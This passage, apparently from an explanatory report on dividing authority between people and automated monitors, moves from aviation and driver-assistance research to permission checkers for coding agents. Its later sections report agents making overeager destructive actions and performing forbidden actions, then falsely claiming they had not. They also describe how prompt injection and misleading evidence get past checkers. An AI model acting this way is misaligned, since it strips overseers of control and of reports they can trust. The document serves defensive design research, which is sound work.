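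Billings offered some evidence for soft limits. One crew had avoided a collision by banking a wide-body jet to 50 degrees. In several other cases, pilots had exceeded the legal limits on acceleration, and nearly all of those aircraft were recovered, though with damage. He thought hard limits would have made these manoeuvres impossible. He gave no count of aircraft that a hard limit had saved from a pilot's mistake, and such cases are probably reported less often. Billings conceded that these emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence for either side.

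The A320's "hard" limits are also not absolute, because pilots can exceed them by switching off parts of the flight control computers. The pilot has no control authority beyond the limits when using the stick, but does have the change authority to remove them. When the aircraft is about to hit a mountain, that change authority is of little use unless the pilot can exercise it within a second or two.

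Billings would have let designers remove the pilot's override only for "truly compelling reasons". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that safety sometimes requires a machine to take authority without being asked, at least temporarily. Both sides agree that people can reason about things a machine has no model of, and that people are sometimes too slow or mistaken. They disagree about which of these matters more in a given emergency, and the answer can differ from one action to the next.

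Designers divide authority differently in different fields. Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, classified 55 systems in which a person and an AI control something together. The AI supervises the person in 23 of them, the person supervises the AI in 9, and each supervises the other in 6. The AI supervises the person in all nine mobility aids, which are mostly powered wheelchairs. Many override the user to avoid a collision, because their designers expect the user to make steering errors. Surgical robots filter out a surgeon's tremor, and some resist cuts outside a planned region, but none makes a cut on the surgeon's behalf. Cimolino and Graham collected novel designs, so the counts don't show what is common in use, but they do show that designers match authority to what they believe about each side's ability.

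### Late braking

Inagaki and Sheridan's argument rests on a simple probability model. In its first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't braked. The computer works in a fixed order:

1. It judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If it judges the situation safe, it does nothing more.
2. If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking.
3. If it finds no braking, it gives support, either by sounding a warning or by applying the brakes.

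The computer can be wrong about whether the situation is safe and about whether the driver is acting. U and S stand for an actual unsafe or safe situation, and A and NA for a driver who is or isn't acting. Quotation marks indicate what the computer has concluded, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it judges a safe situation to be unsafe.

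When the situation is unsafe and the driver isn't braking, a warning prevents the accident with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds)

while automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

The model assumes that the brakes work and that any response the driver makes is good enough. Automatic braking can't do worse on this measure, because the two formulas differ only in the driver's response. How much better it does depends on how often drivers respond.

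In an invented example, the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of cases in which the driver isn't braking, and drivers heed 70% of warnings in time. Automatic braking then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of the accidents, and a warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 66%.

If the computer fails to detect that the driver is already braking, it gives unnecessary support. A warning may then confuse the driver, whereas automatic braking only makes the car slow a little harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this error to be rare because a car's electronics can easily detect whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal.

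A false activation in safe traffic has probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) under either design, but a needless warning is an annoyance, while needless braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this difference but don't quantify it, so their result that braking prevents more accidents isn't yet enough to conclude that a car should brake rather than warn.

### When false braking costs too much

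To add the costs, let *p* be the share of moments without driver braking that are really dangerous, *h* the share of warnings that drivers heed, *H* the cost of an accident, and *B* the extra cost of a false braking over a false warning. Automatic braking is the better choice when

*p* × P("U"|U) × (1 − *h*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × P("U"|S) × *B*.

The left side is the harm from accidents that braking would prevent but a warning wouldn't. The right side is the extra harm from false activations. The term for detecting an inactive driver cancels because it multiplies both sides.

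Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one such moment in 10,000 is dangerous and that the computer wrongly sees danger in one safe moment in 1,000. A million moments would then look like this:

| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 100 | 66 | 94 |
| False activations | 990 | 990 |

Braking prevents 28 more accidents than warning, but it also turns 990 false warnings into false brakings. It is worthwhile if an accident is more than about 35 times as bad as a false braking. If the only harm from false braking is an occasional rear-end crash, and those crashes are as bad as the ones braking prevents, then braking is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in 35 false brakings ends in a crash.

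An agent can be good enough to warn a person but not good enough to act on its own. With these figures, and assuming false warnings do no harm, automatic braking is better than no support if an accident is more than about 11 times as bad as a false braking. If an accident is between 11 and 35 times as bad, a warning is better than automatic braking.

The result is sensitive to two inputs. Cutting the false-danger rate to one in 10,000 lowers the break-even point from 35 to 3.5. If drivers heeded 90% of warnings, the break-even point would instead rise to about 105, because there would be few accidents left for braking to prevent. Ground proximity warnings in airliners may be a kind that people do heed. When Billings wrote, these systems only advised pilots, and crashes into terrain had fallen sharply since the systems' introduction in 1975.

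But *h* can change. In the example, more than nine warnings in ten are false, and drivers who met that many would probably come to heed fewer than 70% of them. At 40%, the break-even point falls to about 18. Inagaki and Sheridan mention the danger of distrust, but their formula doesn't account for it. They also point out that the computer could make fewer false judgments by waiting longer for evidence. Automatic brakes can still work after some delay, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

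### The forbidden lane change

In the second case, the driver takes an action rather than failing to take one. The driver is about to change lanes while a faster car approaches from behind in the next lane. The computer now works in the opposite order. It first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the manoeuvre is safe.

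It can respond in three ways. A warning tells the driver to stop. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, so that the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. The probabilities of preventing the accident are

- warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up after a warning)
- soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up when the wheel stiffens)
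- hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U).

Hard protection performs best for the same reason that automatic braking did. All three designs interfere with a safe lane change equally often, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes, whereas soft protection requires some effort and a warning causes some irritation.

Inferring a driver's intention from glances is harder than detecting a foot on the brake, so the computer will sometimes predict a lane change that nobody planned. An audible warning is then a nuisance, but if the system silently stiffens the steering wheel instead, the driver may not notice, because the added resistance can only be felt when turning the wheel.

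Hard protection is best here at preventing a collision with the car coming up from behind, but that may not be the only danger. In an example from Inagaki (2018), *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* (roughly, "Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly just ahead, and braking hard may not be enough to avoid it. Being struck from the side might then be less bad than hitting the tanker, but a system that checks only the next lane will keep the car heading for the tanker. Inagaki's condition for hard protection is a guarantee that the machine's judgment is never deficient or mistaken. Few systems could meet that condition, so in practice the designer has to estimate how often the person will know of a danger that the agent doesn't take into account.

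### What drivers accepted

Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Yoshitomo Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. Warnings didn't protect drivers who disregarded them. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but didn't fully accept one that physically stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents. They conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want, and they suggest soft protection as a compromise.

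In the original report, *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), participants accepted action by the system as long as it couldn't surprise them. Drivers may therefore have objected to the surprise of a blocked steering wheel rather than the restriction. This matters in practice because a clear explanation can reduce surprise but can't remove the restriction. The simulated computer also made no mistakes, and drivers would have had better grounds for objecting if it had sometimes blocked them wrongly.

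In a later experiment, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008, *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*) found that soft protection works less well when the driver reasons wrongly about an uncertain situation. The person can override the agent and sometimes does so by mistake.

In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) had 42 people overtake slower cars in a simulator once a week for four weeks. In the first week they had no help. After that, the system took over the steering if the other car was hidden in the blind spot (hard protection), and otherwise stiffened the wheel and sounded an alarm (soft protection). It also slowed the driver's car if a fast car was approaching from behind. Participants read a short description before the second week's tests, then had half an hour of illustrated training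 before the third and half an hour of guided practice before the fourth. The researchers counted a crash whenever the cars came within one second of colliding.

| Crashes | Blind spot (hard) | Partly visible car (soft) | Fast car behind (soft) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 35 of 42 | 21 of 84 | 21 of 42 | 77 of 168 |
| Support, short description | 9 of 42 | 1 of 84 | 16 of 42 | 26 of 168 |
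| Support, illustrated training | 1 of 42 | 0 of 84 | 7 of 42 | 8 of 168 |
| Support, guided practice | 0 of 42 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 168 |

Soft protection almost eliminated crashes when drivers could see part of the other car, but at first it did little when a fast car was approaching from farther back. That car looked far enough away, so drivers who trusted that impression had a reason to turn the stiff wheel anyway. Hard protection had final authority over the steering, but it didn't stop every crash either, since drivers still controlled their speed.

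The weeks came in the same order for everyone, and no group practised without the system, so the improvement can't be credited to training alone. Each hazard also had its own kind of protection, so hard and soft protection can't be compared fairly. Drivers' trust in the system and willingness to use it rose after the illustrated training, then dipped after the guided practice, just as crashes reached zero. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings could have concluded that the system was getting worse.

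A permission checker usually blocks another machine's action, and the user may hardly notice. If Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture is right, people should resent such a block less than a locked steering wheel, unless they asked for the blocked action themselves. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

### Are the two errors independent?

The model multiplies two detection rates, which is correct only if the agent's errors about the traffic and its errors about the driver are statistically independent. Inagaki and Sheridan state this assumption but don't test it. With the braking figures above, a link between the errors hardly matters. Either error alone stops the agent from acting, so it prevents the most accidents when both errors occur on the same occasions. It prevents 95% of the accidents if the errors coincide as often as possible and 94% if they never coincide.

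A link between errors matters more when both must occur to cause trouble. In the lane-change case, the agent may wrongly infer that the driver is about to steer and also misjudge the next lane as occupied. Inagaki and Sheridan treat the chance of both errors as negligible because the product of two small numbers is very small. If the error rates are 5% and 2% and the errors are independent, both occur together 0.1% of the time. If a single fault can cause both, such as a fault in a camera that both judgments rely on, they could occur together as much as 2% of the time, which is 20 times as often.

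The formula also assumes that the agent recognises danger equally well whether or not the driver has noticed it. Fog could break that assumption by obscuring the view of both the driver and the camera. Suppose 10% of dangerous situations occur in fog, and the agent recognises 68% of those and 98% of the rest, which averages to the same 95%. If drivers fail to brake in 9% of the foggy cases and 1% of the clear ones, half of the cases that need the agent occur in fog. The agent therefore recognises only 83% of the cases that need it, and automatic braking prevents 82% of the accidents instead of 94%.

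A detection rate measured across all dangerous situations can overstate how much the agent adds. Its rate on the cases that the person misses is a better measure. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker's rate was almost the same on the commands that testers had approved (88%) as on all of them (89%), so the overall rate was a good estimate of what the checker added, at least for clearly dangerous commands.

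### Choosing who may do what

**What the agent may start.** The case for letting an agent start an action by itself is strongest when the person has too little time, or has already failed to act, and a false start would do limited damage. Braking often meets these conditions. Pausing a coding agent usually does too, unless it is halfway through a change to a live database. Actions that nobody can undo are poor candidates. On the MD-11, which reconfigures many of its own systems after a failure, Douglas avoided fully automating any step that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight. The idling engines show that the agent also needs information about everything its action will affect. A controller that monitors one engine shouldn't be able to shut it down without data on whether the others are running.

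**What the agent may block.** A block should usually be soft if the person might have a good reason that the agent can't see, as with the petrol tanker. A hard block is suitable if there is almost never a good reason to proceed, or if the harm would fall on people who have no say in the override. The choice also depends on how well people use their overrides, which a designer can measure. In Yan's experiment, people who ruled on the model's referrals allowed about three overreaching actions each and slightly fewer useful ones. By that count, a hard block would have done better unless losing a useful action was worse than permitting an overreaching one.

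When there is time and the choice depends on what the person wants or knows, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval. Billings called this *management by consent*. The A320 already did this in one respect, since it wouldn't begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings warned that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming "perfunctory", and approval prompts for coding agents now have that problem.

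**How the person overrides.** An override should take enough effort that nobody does it by habit, but still be quick enough for an emergency. In Muslim and Itoh's simulator, the steering wheel became stiffer as the hazard grew, so the driver could sense the danger from the effort required. Software might similarly require the user to type a database's name before deleting it, which, unlike a second "OK" button, would make clear what is about to be lost.

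**Who may change the settings.** Anyone who works with the system can be allowed to narrow the task agent's freedom, but only someone who isn't waiting for a blocked task to finish should widen it, preferably whoever will answer for the result. Neither the task agent nor the monitoring agent should be able to widen its own authority, except through temporary emergency powers that the designers defined beforehand, as HAVEit's designers did. The control that changes a setting should also be hard to mistake for one that acts on the system. Billings reports two cases in which pilots shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controllers.

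## What the monitoring agent sees and how it decides

A checker that can block unwanted deletions still has to work out what a command will delete and whether the user wanted that. It has a few seconds to do this, using only the evidence its designers give it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose different evidence for the checkers that monitor their coding agents, and both choices have drawbacks.

### One request through auto mode

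In software development, a *branch* is a separate line of work on the same code. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and others, called *remote* branches, on a shared server, where colleagues may also be using them. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete the selected branches.

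Under auto mode, an action like this goes through up to four steps.

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules. A "deny" rule stops it, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run without further review. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would permit almost any code, but keeps narrower ones, which can still be too generous. Git, the version control program, deletes remote branches through its `git push` command, so a user who always allows `git push` could lose the branches at this step.
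2. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or listing branches, run without review. So do most edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The agent's listing of the branches passes here, but the deletion doesn't.
3. Almost everything else goes to the checker, a language model that runs separately from the task agent. It first gives a bare yes or no on whether to block, under an instruction to lean towards blocking.
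4. If that answer is yes, the model judges the action again, this time reasoning before it decides, which removes most of the needless blocks but lets a few more dangerous actions through. It looks for a rule against the action, then for an exception, then for evidence that the user wanted it. Here the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the local branches, so the checker should block it.

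Both checks use the same input and differ only in the final instruction. Most actions pass the first check, so Anthropic's system uses reasoning only for the minority flagged as suspicious.

The checker is instructed to judge an action by what it will do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes the deletion into a script and then runs it, the checker can read the script among the agent's earlier actions. A script that was already in the project is harder to judge because the checker may never see its contents.

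The agent can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second agent that does the work and reports back. For example, it might tell a subagent to delete every remote branch that nobody has touched for six months. A checker that watches only the subagent would mistake this for an explicit order from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task. It then checks each of the subagent's actions, and reviews the whole history at the end in case something the subagent read caused it to misbehave. The first check can stop the delegation, but the final review can only attach a warning to the subagent's report, after any branches have already been deleted.

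### What the checker doesn't read

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations or the results the agent gets from commands, files and web pages.

The checker does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Withholding results from the checker also protects it from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The checker never sees that text, but if the agent obeys, the checker sees an attempt to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it. The agent still reads the file, so a separate scanner checks results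 for planted instructions before the agent sees them and adds a warning if it finds any.

The drawback is that the checker often can't tell where a detail came from. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster and picks the job with the most similar name. The checker receives the command to cancel that job, but not the search result that might show whose job it is.

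Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made the checker worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The miss rate was lowest when the checker saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The set of real overeager actions contained only 52 cases, so small differences between these designs may be due to chance.

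Anthropic has since given the checker some of the missing facts without relying on the agent to report them. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and passes on to the checker whether there are any. The checker also considers whether a repository is public or private, because code that may routinely be sent to a team's private repository is leaked if it goes to a public one. Anthropic made these additions after outside testers found attacks that got past the checker.

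The checker still has incomplete information about repositories. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it assumes that a repository is private unless the repository's name, its host or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up whether the repository is public, the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the checker don't include the result. To make sure the checker has this information, the user has to state in a message that the repository is public.

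Sometimes the agent can supply the missing fact in a form it can't misstate. For example, a command may delete whatever folder a variable refers to, when the checker's transcript doesn't show which folder that is. Anthropic's auto mode blocks such a command until the user names the path or the agent repeats the command with the actual path written out. When the agent writes it out, the path is part of the command, so a false path would change what the computer deletes.

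The checker also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, so that a rule such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the checker. This input fits the design poorly, because projects often include such a file and anyone who can change the project can edit it. Anthropic doesn't let the checker take its formal settings from project files, because a malicious project could then grant itself permissions.

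### Review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a confined environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Under Auto-review, a second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits and decides whether to allow them. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7.

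*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reviewer is separate from the main agent. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which puts pressure on it to treat the boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can measure and improve that decision without changing the main agent.

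The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* gets more evidence than Claude Code's checker does. It receives the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant commands with their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands and network actions, and edits outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
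| The agent's explanations | Left out | Included if the user could see them |
| Results of commands | Left out, apart from facts that Claude Code collects | Included in shortened form |
| Looking things up | Claude Code does it in a few set cases | The reviewer may do it |

In the "cancel my job" example, Codex's reviewer could find out who owns the job. But it is also exposed to text planted by an attacker and to the agent's own account of events, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

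In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that, in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Its false-block rate would be 0.9% if the users were always right. But people often approve requests without much thought, so some of the denials may have been correct, and some of the approvals may have repeated a user's mistake.

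Auto-review also denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI constructed these cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. These results don't cover actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can overwrite the wrong file in its own project folder without approval.

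### Whether the user authorised the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised that a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure was dangerous, but mistook something the user had said for permission. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, and doesn't mention *force-pushing*, which overwrites the history on the server.

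Auto mode deliberately makes permission harder to give than a prohibition. To clear a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch. The permission then covers one action unless the user makes it standing. But "Don't push" blocks every matching action until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. Some blocks, such as those against sending secrets outside the company, stay in place whatever the user says. The main weakness is that Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message that contained the prohibition.

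A checker can apply these rules only if somebody has stated what is allowed. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each task had an answer key that listed what the agent could change. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, but it didn't say whose. The key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

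Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Qwen Code's checker approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. The Qwen Code and Codex checkers therefore blocked permitted actions more often than out-of-scope ones, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

These miss rates are far higher than the 11% in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, mainly because the tests measure different abilities. Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues mostly tested ordinary commands aimed at the wrong object. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checker could not have applied it. The checker could still have blocked these actions because the requests were unclear, as auto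 mode's instructions tell it to do with old branches.

When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to more capable models from each company, misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and intent. Both findings are plausible, since a better model can use the evidence it has better but can't recover a rule that evidence doesn't include.

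The researchers then added one sentence to each request limiting its scope, for example, that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named component. They had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
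| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ from those above because the checkers' answers can vary between runs. In three separate rounds on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

Extra facts about the target helped only when the scope was stated. Across ten model settings, adding command results and details such as ownership barely changed the miss rate under the original requests (58% before, 59% after), but cut it from 9% to 1% when the scope was stated. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs, where the command contains only an identifier. Even with a stated scope, checkers missed 60% of the wrong cancellations when they couldn't read earlier results, compared with 4% when they could. Claude Code withholds this information from its checker to keep attackers' text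 away from it.

Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer rates an action's authorisation and risk separately. In one round with stated scopes, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A designer therefore has to decide whether low risk can ever make up for missing permission, and it probably shouldn't when the action affects a colleague's files.

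These results show what complete instructions can achieve, but most users will give less complete ones. Yang and colleagues took the scope sentences from the answer key and the tasks from a benchmark designed to be ambiguous. When Yan asked people to set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask" and put off the decision.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well checkers judge whether an action is permitted. It kept the action identical and changed only the evidence, for example from an active delegation to a revoked one. With all the evidence written out, two of the eight checkers tested got all 160 cases right. A filter built to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because a refund, for example, looks equally harmless with or without permission.

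They also found that a model can block every forbidden action by accident. In one run, a small model stopped all 80 forbidden actions, 58 of them only because the software couldn't use its answer. It let through 10 of the 80 permitted actions. When the researchers forced its answers into a valid format, it still stopped every forbidden action and let 71 permitted ones through. The results of adding a second checker can also be misleading. On a separate set of access requests, giving a second model a veto removed the first model's only wrong approval, along with 171 correct ones.

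### Writing the rules so that a model can apply them

A scope sentence identifies the objects an agent may touch. The checker also needs rules for which kinds of action to stop, and short rules leave many cases unclear. For example, it is unclear whether a rule that forbids "permanently deleting data" covers moving a file to the trash, or a trial run that only lists what would be deleted.

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 28 such rules on 2,643 synthetic actions. Beno's company, Agent Approve, makes a checker of this kind. Most of the models he tested were *decision models*, which can answer very quickly because they return a probability for each rule and generate no text. The first version of each rule was a one-sentence definition, and the second added examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover.

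With definitions alone, the model that Beno later chose for his product detected 89.3% of the rule violations in the test set and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. With examples and counterexamples, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. Detection improved for all 23 models in this comparison. The interruption rate was so high with definitions alone partly because the checker applies 23 blocking rules to every action, and a false alarm on any one of them interrupts the work.

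For the strongest models, the benefit came from the boundaries themselves. They did about as well when Beno replaced the names of particular commands with general descriptions, and three of them also did about as well when he rewrote the examples as ordinary prose. Weaker models lost accuracy without the names. Nearly every model had trouble when the software cut long actions short. Ten models that had caught every violation in the full-length actions caught only 65% after the cut, because the dangerous part was often in the missing text.

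Language models wrote the test cases and labelled them according to the fuller version of the rules, so some of the "misses" under the short definitions were reasonable readings of vague wording. That weakens the result as a measure of the models but supports the practical advice, since users also write vague rules and expect the checker to apply them as intended.

### Running the command before deciding

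Even clear permission is of little use if the checker can't tell what a command does. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but in some projects the same command could also delete the source code, because a file in each project defines what it deletes.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a checker that runs an agent's command before a language model decides whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's confined workspace, runs the command in that workspace, and holds back the output. It then gives the model a short report of what happened, including which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read, and which network connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. A typical report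 is under a kilobyte, while the full record of the command's activity is about 60 kilobytes.

To test whether this helped, Wu and colleagues created 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode, and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's checker inside Claude Code. In that form, Caper blocked 2% of the safe twins. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the replacement cut harm from 14.8% to 10%. Both checkers ran on the same OpenAI model, which makes the comparison fair, but the figures don't show how auto mode's checker performs with Anthropic's usual model.

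A variant that predicted a command's effects from the command and the files it referred to prevented harm as well as one that observed the effects. But it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1% for the standalone version of Caper. A checker can stop a hidden deletion by blocking suspicious commands, but it has to observe a command's effects to determine whether the command is safe to allow.

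The judgement also has to come from outside the task agent. An alternative system showed the task agent its file changes after each command and let it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Harm remained in 35.3% of the 102 tasks, compared with 7.8% for standalone Caper.

Rehearsal works only for effects that the computer can reverse. Caper disconnects the workspace from the network because restoring a snapshot can't recall a password that has already been sent. Without a network connection, it couldn't rehearse the deletion of remote branches and could only report that the command had tried to reach the server. A harmful program could also detect the rehearsal and behave well until it was over, and Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against an attacker who tried this. Rehearsal added little delay. The checker took about three seconds to decide with or without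 the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command.

### Reading the task agent's internal states

All of these checkers judge an action from the outside. Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can also check them for signs that the model is about to break a rule. At each stage of processing text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *readout* is a simple formula that combines some of these numbers into one score.

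Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained such readouts on four open-weight models, using pairs of simulated tasks that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed an action. Because the training data included the same action with and without permission, the readout couldn't succeed just by recognising risky actions. Immediately before an action, the readout scored a violation higher than an acceptable action 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 58% when the agent had only just read the deciding fact, so the warning comes late.

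Once the agent had written out its plan, a text monitor (a language model that read the plan) did as well as the readout, and slightly better at distinguishing a forbidden action from the same action with permission. The readout's main advantage is speed, since it takes less than a tenth of a second per action and the text monitor took 33 seconds. It may also be more reliable when an agent conceals its reasoning. In a related test on predicting false reports, Fayyazi and colleagues told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, and the readout then clearly outperformed the text monitor.

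To prevent violations, the researchers used the readout to decide when to intervene. At the first warning, they adjusted the model's activations to steer it away from the violation and had it produce the step again. At later warnings, the system asked an approver before running the action. They tested this by replaying tasks from just before a point where the agent had broken a rule. Violations fell from 70% to 9% of replays for one model and from 41% to 7% for another, but only from 35% to 20% and from 78% to 60% for the other two. All four models completed about as many permitted tasks as before. The simulated approver applied the correct rule every time, whereas real approvers make mistakes.

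Intervening once wasn't enough. In the model that improved the most, 70% of the violations that the first intervention initially prevented still happened a few steps later.

The readout appears to detect whether the model treats an action as unauthorised, so it is a poor defence against misunderstandings. When attackers signed planted instructions with the user's name, the agents took them for real requests and the original readout raised no alarm. After the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks, it roughly halved successful attacks on one model and cut them by over a third on another. The readout might also miss good-faith mistakes, such as an agent taking "clean up old branches" to include the remote ones. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test agents trained to hide violations from the readout. It is best used as a quick first check that sends suspicious actions to a slower one.

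Their experiments also give a reason not to let the agent decide when to ask for permission. Some agents performed a forbidden action and then requested approval as if they hadn't yet done it. When the approver refused, the agents reported that they hadn't performed the action. Agents made false reports after 70% of violations with such a late request and 8% of other violations.

### Requirements for other hybrid systems

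A monitor that watches a pump or a driver raises the same design questions, and its job should be narrow. A gate on an insulin pump should decide whether a proposed dose may go ahead and leave the choice of dose to the dosing algorithm. If the gate also aimed to lower glucose quickly, it would tend to allow large doses, much as a coding agent under pressure to finish might approve a deletion it had proposed itself. Keeping the gate separate also lets engineers test it on a set of good and bad doses without running the whole system.

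The gate should use evidence that the party it monitors doesn't write. To find out how much insulin the wearer has already received, it should use the pump's own delivery counter rather than the algorithm's record of what it ordered. Pressure on the brake pedal is better evidence of braking than a driver's spoken "I'm braking". The monitor shouldn't receive everything a sensor or file contains, because an attacker may control some of it. A small trusted program can extract the one fact the monitor needs, as Claude Code does with `git status` and Caper does with its report.

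Finally, somebody has to state what is permitted in enough detail to settle ordinary cases. For the pump, that means a maximum dose, the period it covers, and who may exceed it. Whoever is being watched should have the same statement. When Yang and colleagues reran their 128 tasks with the scope included in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Once they knew the limits, the agents didn't attempt most of the actions that the checkers had failed to stop.

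## Choosing when the agent intervenes

Even with good evidence and clear rules, a monitoring agent is seldom certain that an action will do harm, so its designer has to decide how likely the harm must be before the agent steps in. If the danger builds gradually, the designer also has to decide how long the agent should wait for better evidence.

### The cost threshold

Let *q* be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the agent knows about it. C_false is the cost of blocking a harmless action, and C_miss is the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking costs (1 − *q*) × C_false on average, because a block does damage only when the action was harmless. Allowing the action costs *q* × C_miss on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

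*q* × C_miss > (1 − *q*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*q* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If blocking a harmless action wastes 1 minute of a developer's time and missing a harmful one leads to 600 minutes of repair work, the agent should block any action with more than a 1 in 601 chance (about 0.17%) of being harmful. This includes some actions that are 99.8% likely to be harmless. At that threshold, an average of 600 out of every 601 blocks are mistaken and waste ten hours in total, which equals the ten hours saved by the one correct block.

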